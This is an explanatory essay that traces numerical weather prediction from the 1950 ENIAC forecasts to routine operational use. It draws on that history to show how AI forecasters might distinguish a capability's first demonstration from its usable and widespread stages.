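# From Demonstration to Everyday Use: What the History of Numerical Weather Prediction Tells AI Forecasters

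## What separates a demonstration from a usable capability

In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate later states. Such calculations are now central to all weather forecasts and warnings, according to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*. The first computer forecasts date from 1950, when a group from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton borrowed ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army had commissioned to calculate the paths of shells. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) reported that a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. The work was good evidence for the method, but the forecasts had no practical use. They covered four cases from January and February 1949, and even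 a forecast of current weather would have been finished only as the weather arrived, too late to help a farmer or a pilot.

Jule Charney, the meteorologist who led the group, was not troubled by the long running time. In a 1955 address quoted in *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch 2008), he called it "purely a technological problem" and said that two years after the ENIAC forecasts, the institute's own computer made the same forecast in five minutes. But *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, Morone and Gillis's account from inside the US National Weather Service, dates the first steadily increasing and useful skill of the American computer forecasts to 1958. (Skill means how much better a forecast is than a simple reference, such as assuming that nothing changes.) Anyone who had watched only the running time would have expected useful forecasts about six years too early.

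People who forecast AI face a similar gap. When a laboratory shows, at great expense, that a system can do something new, others want to know when they will have it too. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as having it.

### Demonstration, usable, widespread

A *demonstration*, or proof of concept, is the first time anyone shows that a capability works at all, however much money or effort it takes. A capability is *usable*, or deployable, once it is good, fast, reliable and cheap enough that someone routinely relies on it in place of what they did before. It is *widespread* once most of those who could benefit use it routinely. The *lag* is the time between the demonstration and one of these later points, so a lag of "eight years" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it runs to first routine use or to widespread use.

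Part of the definition of a usable forecast dates from 1922. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had tried to compute a forecast by hand, hoped that people might some day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances", and do so for less than the information was worth. This covers speed and cost but leaves out the comparison with existing practice, which turned out to matter a great deal. Before computers, as Lynch describes in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, forecasters plotted observations on a map, drew lines through points of equal pressure, and used memory, rules of thumb and similar maps from the past to judge what would come next. Computer forecasts had to beat this crude method, and Morone and Gillis concede that the first routine American ones, in 1955, could not compete with it.

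Meteorologists call a forecast "operational" when a weather service produces it on a regular schedule and takes responsibility for it. In a 2025 announcement reposted by GeoGarage (2025), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European states run together, explained the word as meaning that the system is openly available and has support around the clock. These are commitments by the supplier, so "operational" is not a synonym for "usable". Whether forecasters then drop the old method and rely on the new one has to be checked separately.

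In early 1950, the question of when computers would forecast the weather had several correct answers, depending on what counted as forecasting. The demonstration came that spring, twice-daily production in the United States began in 1955, and forecasts with useful skill followed in 1958. Wider use came later still. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) gives the year in which each of five countries first ran operational computer forecasts: Sweden in 1954, the United States in 1955, Japan in 1959, Canada in 1963 and the United Kingdom in 1965. Most of the world's weather services are not on this list.

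The question "When will AI do X?" can refer to several different events. If X is preparing a mid-sized company's tax return, the demonstration comes when a system completes one return correctly, perhaps after a week of computing and with its developers standing by. The capability is usable when some accounting firm routinely uses the system to prepare its returns and no longer does the work the old way. It is widespread when most such firms do the same. Two forecasters could give dates ten years apart and both be right because they had different events in mind.

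The capability also needs a careful definition, because a vague one lets a forecaster choose the date of the demonstration afterwards. In 1908 the Austrian meteorologist Felix Exner published a calculated pressure change for a four-hour period in January 1895, and it agreed reasonably well with the observed one. Exner assumed, among other simplifications, that the pressure pattern drifted from the west at a constant speed, and he stressed how limited the method was. The demonstration dates from 1908 if the capability is calculating a realistic pressure change for one favourable case, but from 1950 if it is computing by machine how the large-scale flow of the atmosphere develops over a day.

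### How a numerical forecast works

Numerical weather prediction was planned before the computer existed. In *El problema de la predicción del tiempo* (1904), the Spanish translation of a paper written in German, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes set two conditions for a rational forecast. Forecasters must know accurately enough both the present state of the atmosphere and the laws by which one state develops into the next. Bjerknes thought physics already met the second condition, because he had seven equations for the seven quantities to be tracked at every point (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind). The first was harder to meet because weather services had no daily reports from the sea or the upper air. He did not expect an exact solution, and proposed instead to draw maps of the present state, derive from them the maps for an hour later,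 and repeat the process.

A modern forecast follows much the same route.

1. **Observe.** Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. Morone and Gillis put the American intake at more than 210 million observations a day, most of them from satellites.

2. **Estimate the present state on a grid.** The measurements lie scattered in space and time, while the equations need a value at every point of a regular grid. In 1950 the Princeton group took its values from maps that the US Weather Bureau's analysts had drawn by hand, for a grid of 19 by 16 points with a spacing of 736 kilometres. Today, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, the centre combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous run. This is data assimilation, and its product, the estimate from which the new forecast starts, goes by the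 name of initial conditions.

3. **Step the equations forward.** From the values at a grid point and its neighbours, the equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing there. In the simplest scheme the computer then applies one rule everywhere:

   new value = old value + (rate of change × time step)

The Princeton calculation followed a single quantity, the height above sea level at which the air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at the ground. If that height is 5,500 metres at one location and is falling by 4 metres an hour, it will be 5,496 metres an hour later. By then the neighbouring values have changed too, so the computer must recalculate all the rates before the next step. A one-day forecast with one-hour steps takes 24 rounds.

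4. **Interpret the result.** The output is a set of numbers on a grid, and somebody has to turn it into a statement about rain in a particular town. Morone and Gillis report that human forecasters have consistently improved on the raw computer output by interpreting it. Swedish forecasters, who were among the first to work with such output, even had an anonymous user guide. According to Yang, it advised them to accept the computed forecast in general, and it listed the situations in which the computer tended to go wrong.

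Each step uses the output of the one before it, so even a very fast calculation gives a poor forecast if it starts from a poor estimate of the present state. All four steps together have to finish well before the weather arrives. The 1950 figure of 24 hours covered mainly the third step and the punched-card handling it required.

### Inference-time reasoning and cost per task

The main AI capability used as an example here is *inference-time reasoning*. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, costs money once to train and again each time it answers, because every answer takes computation. Engineers call this computation inference. Models write their answers in small pieces of text called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Inference-time reasoning means using more computation at this stage to get a better answer from an already trained model. The model may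 write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or it may make many separate attempts, from which a vote or an automatic check picks one.

Repeated attempts show most simply why this works and why it gets expensive. If a single attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

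With *p* at 5 percent, 14 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 51 percent, 45 attempts to about 90 percent and 90 attempts to about 99 percent. Repeated attempts can therefore make a model that usually fails succeed almost every time, at 90 times the cost. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit, because attempts by the same model tend to share the same mistakes, and a person or program must recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. That is easy when the answer is computer code that must pass a test, but hard when it is a business plan.

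The cost per task is then roughly

number of attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token,

plus whatever the checking costs. Take an invented price of $10 per million tokens. A short answer of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. A long chain of reasoning of 50,000 tokens costs 50 cents, and a hundred such chains cost $50. The model is the same in all three cases, and so is the price list, but the cost of the task has risen 5,000-fold. If the system then solves only half of the tasks it attempts, the cost per *solved* task doubles again.

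The best results of a new AI method are often expensive at first. Researchers testing whether something is possible at all have little reason to economise, and they can make extra attempts immediately, whereas a cheaper method takes time to find. The ENIAC group was in much the same position. It lost many hours to sorting and reading cards, and later estimated that with a well-drilled routine the same machine could have made the forecast in as little as 12 hours.

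A selection effect also makes first demonstrations expensive. If the price of a result falls every month, and the best-funded laboratory will pay up to some limit to be first, it will succeed when the price reaches that limit. The first success then costs about as much as anyone was willing to pay, even if the method is on its way to becoming very cheap. A high price at the demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the capability will stay expensive. It is also no evidence that the price will fall fast, which can only be judged by measuring how prices have moved. Some new capabilities appear in a newly trained model at the ordinary price of an answer, and in those cases cost never held back their use.

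### The dates

*The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) at SMHI* (Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2016) places the world's first operational numerical weather forecast in Stockholm in 1954. Yang dates the first real-time use to a military exercise that September, and History of Information's *The Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service Computes the First Routine Real-Time* dates the start of regular forecasts, three a week, to December. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF announced that it had put into operation a system that learns from past data how the weather develops, which runs beside the centre's physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025).

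| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Idea: Bjerknes states the two conditions for a rational forecast | Bjerknes |
| 1922 | Hand calculation: Richardson publishes his trial forecast | *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* |
| Spring 1950 | First computer forecasts, on ENIAC | Charney and colleagues |
| December 1954 | First routine forecasts, in Sweden, three times a week | History of Information |
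| Mid-1955 | Routine forecasts in the United States, twice a day | Morone and Gillis |
| 1958 | First useful skill in the American routine forecasts | Morone and Gillis |
| February 2025 | Machine-learned forecasts in operation at ECMWF | ECMWF |

### What one case can tell a forecaster

This table covers only one case, so its figures, such as eight years from demonstration to useful skill, can't serve as base rates for AI. A base rate is the share of comparable cases that turned out a certain way, such as the share of costly first demonstrations that led to a usable product within five years. Estimating one takes many cases, chosen without regard to how they ended. Numerical weather prediction is famous because it succeeded, and demonstrations that led to nothing useful seldom get a written history.

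Counting each country as a separate case does not solve the problem, because all five of Yang's countries were following up the same demonstration, and some of the same people carried it from one to another. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who helped to start the Princeton project, led the Swedish effort. Kanzaburo Gambo spent 1952 to 1954 at Princeton before returning to the group in Tokyo. Measured from 1950, Yang's dates give lags to first operational use of 4, 5, 9, 13 and 15 years. These lags show how unevenly a single capability can spread, even among countries that all knew about it from the start.

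A single case is better suited to identifying which conditions to check. Lynch lists four obstacles Richardson faced: upper-air observations were rare and came too late, the numerical methods were unstable in ways nobody understood, theorists did not yet grasp how forces in the atmosphere stay nearly in balance, and the forecasts required far more arithmetic than any team of people could do. Only the last is about computing power. Someone judging a new AI capability can similarly ask whether the system gets the information it needs in time, whether the method works outside the cases its developers chose to show, and whether anyone understands its failures well enough to prevent them. They cannot infer the answers from the history, because an obstacle that took meteorologists years to overcome may be trivial for software, or vice versa.

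The five-minute forecast of 1952 is enough to refute the claim that a capability becomes useful as soon as the computation is fast enough. But a single case doesn't establish that other obstacles always take longer to overcome than slow computing. Yang draws a different kind of lesson from the same history, advising governments that want AI to speed up science to secure computers, build capable institutions and attract talented people. That advice is about which country gets there first, and it leaves open how long a costly AI capability takes to become cheap.

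## Establishing what the 1950 computer forecasts showed

Measuring the lag between a demonstration and everyday use requires knowing what the demonstration showed. This is possible for the ENIAC forecasts because Charney and colleagues described their method and failures in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work more than fifty years later. The forecasts covered North America and parts of the Atlantic and Europe. The group forecast only the height of the 500-millibar surface, which can be used to work out the large-scale wind about five kilometres up. They did not try to forecast rain, cloud or the temperature at the ground.

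### The equation

The group worked with a drastically simplified atmosphere. Lynch (2016), in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction*, lists three assumptions: the air forms a single layer, it neither spreads out nor piles up anywhere, and each parcel of air keeps its absolute vorticity, a measure of its total spin. Meteorologists call an atmosphere barotropic when the density of the air depends only on its pressure. Warm and cold air then never lie side by side at the same pressure, and one layer can stand for the whole depth. The forecast equation is

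d(ζ + *f*)/d*t* = 0.

- ζ (zeta) is the relative vorticity, the spin of the air about a vertical axis as seen from the ground. Anticlockwise spin counts as positive.
- *f* is the planetary vorticity, the spin that air has because the Earth itself turns. It equals twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude, so it is zero at the equator and largest at the North Pole.
- d/d*t* is the rate of change for a parcel of air as it travels, which differs from the change at a fixed place.

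A parcel at 40° north with no spin relative to the ground has an *f* of about 0.94 (in units of one ten-thousandth per second). If it drifts to 50° north, *f* rises to about 1.12, so ζ must fall to −0.18 to keep their sum the same. The parcel starts to turn clockwise, and its path bends back towards the south. The large waves in the westerly winds behave in much the same way.

To make a forecast, the group rewrote the equation in terms of the height *z* of the pressure surface. At that level the wind blows nearly along the height contours, and faster where they lie close together, so a height map also gives the wind and its spin. The equation becomes

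∇²(∂*z*/∂*t*) = J(η, *z*), with η = (*g*/*f*)∇²*z* + *f*.

Here η is the absolute vorticity and *g* is gravity. The symbol ∇² measures how far the value at a point lies below the values around it, and J measures how fast the wind brings in air with a different vorticity. The computer calculates the right-hand side from the current map and solves for ∂*z*/∂*t*, the rate of change it needs for the next time step.

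A fuller set of equations was available, but it also described gravity waves, which travel at about 300 metres a second and matter little to the weather. If the time step is too long for the fastest wave, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Charney and colleagues estimated that the fuller equations would need steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast. By late 1947, Charney had worked out how to remove these waves from the equations (Phillips 1995, *Jule Gregory Charney*). The simplified equations were still too demanding for the computer planned at Princeton, so he averaged them over the depth of the atmosphere to get a single layer. On ENIAC, the group began with one-hour steps and found that three-hour steps gave practically the same forecast, so a one-day forecast needed only eight steps.

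Real storms can grow by drawing energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, which meteorologists call a baroclinic process. Storms cannot grow this way in the simplified single-layer model, because spin only moves from place to place.

### Thirty-three days for four forecasts

The group had meant to use Princeton's own computer, but it was behind schedule, so they used ENIAC. Martin's *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality* shows a page from the log they kept there from 5 March to 6 April 1950. Five meteorologists (Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft, John Freeman, George Platzman and Joseph Smagorinsky) worked around the clock, and John von Neumann telephoned several times to check on progress and give advice.

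Most of the crew's trouble came from ENIAC's small memory. The grid had 304 points, but the machine could hold at most twenty ten-digit numbers, which Martin estimates at about 100 bytes. It therefore punched the results of each operation onto cards, which the crew sorted and merged on separate equipment before feeding them back in. Lynch, drawing on a lecture Platzman published in 1979, counts 14 card operations per time step, or 336 for a one-day forecast in one-hour steps. The crew also had to set more than 5,000 switches by hand, and the machine typically failed every few hours.

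The four forecasts used about 100,000 cards and a million multiplications and divisions, and the trial runs beforehand used about as many again. Each forecast took about 250,000 multiplications and divisions. Martin gives ENIAC's multiplication time as 0.0028 seconds, so if all of these had been multiplications, they would have taken less than 12 minutes. The arithmetic took longer than that because divisions were slower and ENIAC also had to do additions, but it can account for only a small part of a 24-hour run.

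Phillips writes that the first forecast took longer than 24 hours, largely because of breakdowns, and Lynch treats 24 hours as the pace the team could keep when ENIAC did not fail. Averaged over the whole expedition, each finished forecast took about eight days. Only the authors' 12-hour estimate refers to routine use, and it was a judgement from experience that nobody had tested.

### How good the forecasts were

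Charney and colleagues chose their cases from weather more than a year old, so they could see how it had developed before choosing. They looked for days when the interesting changes took place over North America or Europe, where the observations were best, which favoured the method. But they also made the test harder by looking for weather systems too large for simple drift or the theory of small waves to explain. Two of the four forecasts started on consecutive days, 30 and 31 January 1949, so the cases cover three separate spells of weather.

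The team judged the four forecasts by eye. The 5 January forecast, which covered an intense storm over the United States, was "uniformly poor". The computed storm moved much too little and had the wrong shape. The 30 January forecast got several large features right but missed the strengthening of a major trough (an elongated area of low pressure) over the eastern United States. The 31 January forecast was better still. The 13 February forecast was hard to judge because much of the weather activity was over the Atlantic, where there were virtually no data. Across all four forecasts, 16 of 20 troughs moved too slowly.

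The group blamed the coarse grid for much of the failure on 5 January, and the missing baroclinic processes for several other errors. The starting maps also caused errors, because the Weather Bureau's analysts cared more about drawing smooth contours than about spacing them correctly, and the spacing determines the wind speed. The group had expected these errors to average out in the calculation, but they did not always.

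The 1950 paper does not compare its forecasts with a simple reference. Richardson, whose hand-computed forecast had failed badly, made such a comparison after Charney sent him the maps. He asked his wife Dorothy whether the starting map or the forecast map looked more like the weather that followed, which amounts to a test against persistence, the assumption that nothing changes. In a letter quoted by Phillips, Richardson reported her verdict that the forecast "has it on average, but only slightly".

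*The ENIAC Integrations* (Lynch, 2008) quantified the comparison. The original height maps existed only as drawings, so Lynch took his starting data from a reanalysis, a modern reconstruction of past weather made by running old observations through a single data-assimilation system. His program, which the paper offers for download, follows the 1950 method exactly, including its treatment of the edges of the map. The reconstructed maps differ from the originals in places. For example, the Weather Bureau's map for 6 January shows an area of low pressure over the Gulf of California that is missing from the reanalysis. But the storm is too slow and misshapen in both the old and new forecasts from 5 January, which suggests that Lynch was testing the same method.

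He used two main scores, and lower is better on both. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is a typical error in metres, with large errors weighted more heavily. The S1 score measures the error in the height differences between neighbouring points, as a percentage of the size of those differences. These differences determine the wind.

| Forecast from | RMS, persistence | RMS, 1950 equation | RMS, modified equation | S1, persistence | S1, 1950 equation | S1, modified equation |
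|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 95 | 113 | 107 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| 30 January | 115 | 99 | 89 | 63 | 46 | 44 |
| 31 January | 89 | 93 | 88 | 58 | 46 | 45 |
| 13 February | 81 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 39 | 37 |

By RMS error, a forecast of no change was better than the 1950 computer forecast in three cases out of four, though one of the three was nearly a tie. By S1, the computer forecasts were better in all four cases, three of them comfortably. The two scores differ partly because the computed maps were too high or too low as a whole, with average errors of between 31 and 56 metres. Such a shift raises the RMS error but doesn't change the slopes of the map, and so doesn't change the winds. With the average error removed from both sets of forecasts (by subtracting its square from the square of the RMS error), the computer forecasts were clearly better on 30 January and 13 February, tied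 on 31 January and slightly worse on 5 January. The forecasters of 1950 couldn't have made this correction in advance, since the shift went the other way in one of the cases. S1 is the better guide for a pilot who wants to know the wind, and by that score the computer forecasts had some skill.

The "modified equation" in the table is a small change that Phillips had recommended. The 1950 group ignored a term for how *f* varies with latitude when they calculated the spin from the height map. Lynch avoided this omission by forecasting a closely related quantity, the streamfunction, whose contours the wind follows exactly. The change cut the RMS error in every case, by 5 to 10 metres, so that the computer forecast beats persistence on that measure in three cases instead of one. Lynch admits that four cases are limited evidence, but the group might have had better forecasts from the same machine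 and maps. They had little chance to find out, because every variant would have required another round of cards and switches, whereas Lynch's laptop ran the main calculation in about 30 milliseconds. First demonstrations may often understate what a method can do in this way, because nobody has yet been able to try a second version.

### The part that luck played

The accuracy of the 1950 forecasts was probably not a complete surprise. Lynch (2007) writes in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* that nobody seriously believed the barotropic equation could give an accurate forecast, and Charney later recalled that the group "were all rather surprised" by how good the results were. But Phillips reports that Charney and Arnt Eliassen had already tested an even simpler version without a computer. Those results impressed Jerome Namias, who ran long-range forecasting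 at the Weather Bureau, so much that he urged Washington to begin operational tests at once. The 1950 paper also gives a physical reason for hope, which is that the atmosphere seemed to be close to barotropic except during sporadic, violent outbreaks.

Yang calls the good result "circumstantial good luck" and argues that the model's assumptions suited American east coast weather better than the Atlantic weather British forecasters faced. That may be true in general, but the four cases do little to support it. The worst forecast was of a storm over the United States, and one of the successes was the wind shift over the North Sea.

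The luck did more harm by raising expectations for later models. People expected that if a model with no contrast between warm and cold air could do this well, one that included it should do better. Charney and colleagues already had some evidence for this. For 30 January, they used a more realistic model to calculate how the heights would begin to change around the trough that the simple forecast had missed, and the result matched the observed changes much more closely. But this was a single case, which they chose because the simple model had failed there, and the match was good only after they decided to ignore temperature changes in the stratosphere.

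The Princeton group then had a more impressive success with models of two and three layers. They tried these on a severe storm that had struck the eastern United States at Thanksgiving 1950, and after some tuning they reproduced its growth reasonably well. Phillips regards this as a vindication of Charney's theory of how storms develop. Lynch calls it "something of a fluke", because the multi-layer models went on to do consistently worse than the single-layer one, which the American service went back to using for its regular forecasts. Both can be right, since a model tuned to one storm may well contain the correct mechanism and still make large errors on an ordinary day.

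### A checklist for reading a demonstration

These questions apply as well to an AI result as to a weather forecast.

1. How many cases were there, and were they independent? A system that succeeds half the time will get four out of four about once in 16 attempts. If the cases resemble each other, as two consecutive days of weather do, even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks.

2. Who chose the cases, and what did they know when they chose? Developers who pick their own examples after seeing the answers can favour their method without meaning to. It counts in their favour if they publish the failures too, as the ENIAC group did.

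3. What did they compare the result with? The reference should be what people would do otherwise, and it is worth checking a second score, because a demonstration can win on one and lose on another. For an AI system that drafts contracts, the comparison might be a lawyer with a template.

4. What did it cost in money, and who paid? The US Army lent ENIAC to the meteorologists, and their paper puts no price on the machine's time. With AI the bill should include every attempt behind the reported answer, which matters a great deal for results such as that of OpenAI's o3 model on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles.

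5. How long did it take from the question to the answer, including breakdowns and false starts? It helps to separate the computing from the handling around it, because a faster processor shortens only the first. The handling may shrink with practice, or only with a different kind of machine.

6. How much did people help? Klara von Neumann taught the ENIAC group how to code for the machine and checked their final program, Platzman and the laboratory's staff helped with the coding, and analysts had drawn the starting maps by hand. In an AI demonstration the equivalent work includes writing the instructions, restarting failed runs and picking the best of several answers.

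7. Which simplification made it work, and where does it stop holding? For ENIAC it was the single layer of air, which fails when storms are growing fast, and those are the days when people most want a forecast. An AI system may depend in the same way on tasks that a program can check automatically, in which case its success rate on those tasks is a poor guide to work that only an expert can judge.

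## Deciding when computer forecasts became usable

The ENIAC group chose which days to forecast and had no deadline, whereas a weather service has to forecast every day, on time, and already employs people who can do the job by hand. American computer forecasts took about ten years to get from the ENIAC experiments to everyday use in a weather service. When they became usable within those ten years depends on the test applied.

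The weather services date operational numerical forecasting from 1954, which is generous. *50th Anniversary of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* (2007) describes the symposium they held in June 2004 to mark the anniversary. In 1954, the Americans were still setting up the unit that would issue the forecasts, and it issued its first in 1955.

### From the joint unit to useful forecasts

In late 1952 the heads of the US Weather Bureau and of the Air Force and Navy weather services asked a group of advisers to look into numerical forecasting. Yang reports that in the summer of 1953 the advisers recommended a joint unit and warned that the work would be slow and difficult. Each of the three services agreed to supply a third of the staff and money, according to Frederick Shuman's *Weather Prediction* (1979).

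The Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit started on 1 July 1954. Yang puts this a year earlier, but Morone and Gillis and *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018; a different Yang) both give 1954. With the later date, the advisers would also have had time to report before the unit started. In February 1955 the Weather Bureau bought the last of the 19 IBM 701s, which IBM had assembled from spare parts. The unit issued its first operational forecast on 6 May and by the summer was producing two a day.

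Computing time was no longer the obstacle, because by Shuman's figures the 701 needed only 45 to 60 minutes for a one-day forecast with a single-layer model. But the unit began with a three-level model, of the kind that had reproduced the Thanksgiving storm of 1950. According to White and colleagues, forecasters found it of very little use, so the unit replaced it with a two-level model. That failed as well, and the unit fell back on a single-layer model.

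The single-layer forecasts were no good at first either, but the model was simple enough for the staff to find out why. Errors had few possible sources, whereas in a model with several levels, an error at one level soon spreads to the others and its source is much harder to find. By 1958 the unit had a better way of estimating rates of change from grid-point values, and a computer now prepared the starting maps. With these changes, the single-layer model produced forecasts that arrived on time and were clearly better than before.

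According to Morone and Gillis, a three-layer model entered service in 1962. The Americans had therefore been right that models with several levels would eventually do better, but they were seven years early. By then the unit had split up because its three sponsors wanted different things from it. White and colleagues date the split to January 1958, while Shuman dates it to 1961. The Weather Bureau's share became the National Meteorological Center.

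### The S1 record

We can tell when a new method overtook an old one only if someone measured how well the old one performed. *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record* (Hirano, 1992) traces the US centre's S1 scores back to 1947, eight years before its first routine computer forecast.

This is the score that Lynch used for the ENIAC forecasts. To calculate it, one takes the difference in height (or pressure) between each pair of neighbouring points, both on the forecast map and on the map drawn from later observations. Then, ignoring plus and minus signs in the totals,

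S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the forecast differences) ÷ (sum of the larger difference in each pair, forecast or observed).

Suppose the height falls by 60 metres between one pair of points and by 40 metres between another, and the forecast map shows falls of 45 and 50 metres. The errors are 15 and 10 metres, which add up to 25. The larger of the actual and forecast falls is 60 metres for the first pair and 50 for the second, which add up to 110. S1 is the first total as a percentage of the second, or about 23. A perfect map scores 0, and a flat one scores 100.

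In practice forecasters used a narrower range. Shuman describes a chart with an S1 of 70 as worthless and one with an S1 of 20 as virtually perfect, and he converts the score into a percentage:

skill = 2 × (70 − S1).

Shuman's *Numerical Weather Prediction* (1977) applies this formula to the centre's 36-hour forecasts of the 500-millibar surface over North America. Skill rose from about 30 percent to about 60 percent in the first twenty years of numerical forecasting. The table converts those percentages back to S1 scores.

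| S1 | Shuman's skill | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | A "worthless" chart |
| About 55 | About 30% | American 36-hour forecasts at the start of the numerical era |
| About 40 | About 60% | The same forecasts about twenty years later |
| 20 | 100% | A "virtually perfect" chart |

These percentages do not measure improvement over persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. In Lynch's reconstruction of the four ENIAC cases, persistence scored between 50 and 63 on S1, which Shuman's formula would convert to a skill of 14 to 40 percent. The comparison is rough because Lynch's cases cover a different area and only 24 hours, but persistence could evidently earn a respectable percentage.

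The upper end of the scale is also out of date. White and colleagues report that 36-hour forecasts now score better than the level that counted as perfect in 1954, and that 72-hour forecasts have reached it. They attribute this to computed maps being more precise than hand-drawn ones. The old limit partly reflected how well people could draw the maps used to score the forecasts.

### How the date moves with the test

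The American forecasts passed the various tests over a period of ten years.

| Test | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better than persistence | 1950, by S1 | All four ENIAC forecasts, in Lynch's reconstruction |
| Computed before the weather arrives | 1952 | Five-minute forecast on the Princeton computer |
| Issued routinely | 1955 | First operational forecast on 6 May (White and colleagues) |
| Useful skill | 1958 | Improved single-layer model (Morone and Gillis) |
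| Better than human forecasters | About 1960 | Upturn in the forecasts' record (Yang) |
| Relied on by forecasters | By September 1960 | New rainfall group built around computer forecasts (Shuman) |

The forecasts beat persistence five years before anyone issued them routinely. Persistence is easy to beat, but the routine forecasts of 1955 had to compete with manual ones, which was a much harder test.

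Comparing computer forecasts with human ones also becomes harder over time, because once forecasters can see the computed chart, their own forecasts are no longer an independent standard. Morone and Gillis found that people have consistently improved on computer output, but those people had seen the output, so the computer alone could still have been better than a person alone.

The definition of "usable" requires reliance, which is the hardest of these to put a date on. Shuman offers two signs of it. In his chart of the centre's 36-hour forecasts, the label on the scores changes from "subjective" to "barotropic", which shows that a computed map replaced the hand-made one as the centre's main guidance. And in September 1960 the centre set up a group to forecast rainfall amounts, because its staff had realised how much the computer forecasts could help. On this evidence, the American forecasts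 became usable between 1958 and 1960, eight to ten years after the demonstration.

When computer forecasts became usable also depends on the kind of forecast a user needed. Over the first twenty years, the range of useful forecasts of large-scale winds grew from about three days to about six. By 1977 virtually every commercial flight within or leaving the United States used a flight plan based on the centre's computed winds and temperatures. Forecasts of whether it would rain improved only gradually, and stopped improving in the mid-1960s. Forecasts of heavy rain improved sharply when the special group began work, then hardly changed for fifteen years.

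The whole capability may have become usable earlier in Sweden. In September 1954, 45,000 Swedish troops on manoeuvres were practising protection against nuclear weapons, and the air force needed forecasts of the upper winds to tell where fallout would drift. Yang calls the computer forecasts tremendously successful compared with the hand-made ones. If the air force relied on the regular forecasts that began in December, the capability was usable within five years of the ENIAC forecasts. The evidence for this date is weaker than for the American one, since Yang gives no error scores for the Swedish forecasts. But the Swedish case shows that forecasts can be usable by someone four or more years before they are usable by the American weather service.

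A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by first writing down a test that specifies the user, the task, the comparison and the period. For the system that prepares tax returns, a test might read: "For one full filing season, at least one accounting firm with more than fifty staff uses the system to prepare most of its business returns, and the tax authority corrects no more of them than in the season before." People could check whether this had happened, whereas they could argue for years about whether "AI can do tax returns." The test also requires the firm to know its error rate beforehand, which many firms may not. Without the scores from before 1955, the American weather service would have had only its forecasters' impressions for comparison.

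### Launching before the forecasts were good

For three years, the joint unit issued forecasts that were worse than the ones people already had. Yang writes that the unit decided early on to produce forecasts every day and send them to forecasters, rather than work on tools to help the forecasters.

Morone and Gillis think the choice turned out well, because daily operation pushed the staff to find the models' faults quickly and fix them in practical ways. This is plausible. If a fault spoils one forecast in fifty, a trial of four cases, like ENIAC's, has about an 8 percent chance of including a spoiled one, while a unit that issues two forecasts a day will see about fifteen a year. Such a unit also cannot choose which days to forecast, and it has to cope with late or garbled observations, which a researcher working with old maps may never notice. Yang credits the decision with making the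 unit concentrate early on handling its data automatically.

On the other side, a researcher could get many of the same benefits by running the model on a long series of past days, without a deadline or an audience for the failures. Bad forecasts can also lose the goodwill that a later, better version will need. *Scientific forecasting?* (Martin-Nielsen, 2017) describes how senior staff at Britain's Meteorological Office made this kind of argument in 1965, when the physicist John Mason took over as director, and asked for at least another six to twelve months of research and testing. Mason overruled them, launched the forecasts on 2 November, a month after arriving, and invited the press. His deputy thought the press conference a "great risk" to the Office's reputation. The concern was reasonable, because although the first forecast was excellent, according to Yang it was also the best one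 for the next several months.

An early launch was tolerable in the United States because the old method kept running. Forecasters could ignore the computed charts, so they lost little more than the time it took to look at a bad one. The argument for launching early is much weaker when a system acts on its own output, or when the people who used to do the work have already left.

It is also unclear whether the early launch saved much time. The Americans got their own computer in early 1955 and were beginning to beat manual forecasts around 1960, about five years later. The British got theirs in early 1959. By early 1965, Martin-Nielsen writes, the committee that oversaw the Office's research was reporting trials in which computed charts were better than hand-made ones. The British therefore took about six years, with a slower machine and a more demanding model, but they had the American experience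 to learn from. A comparison of two countries that differed in so many ways can't settle the question.

Adoption dates can exaggerate how far one country lagged behind another. Britain began routine computer forecasts ten years after the United States, but its forecasts became better than manual ones only about five years after American forecasts did. The rest of the gap arose because the Americans launched while their forecasts were still poor, whereas the British waited until theirs were good.

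### Why some countries started earlier

To show how much computers mattered, Yang cites a strong correlation between the year a country got its first weather computer and the year it began operational forecasting. The table below combines his dates with more precise ones from White and colleagues and from Martin-Nielsen.

| Country | Computer | Available | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
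| Sweden | BESK | December 1953 | September 1954 |
| United States | IBM 701 | February 1955 | May 1955 |
| Japan | IBM 704 | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | Bendix G-20 | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | Ferranti Mercury | Early 1959 | November 1965 |

(Yang calls the British machine a Ferranti Meteor, but Martin-Nielsen explains that "Meteor" was the staff's nickname for their Mercury.)

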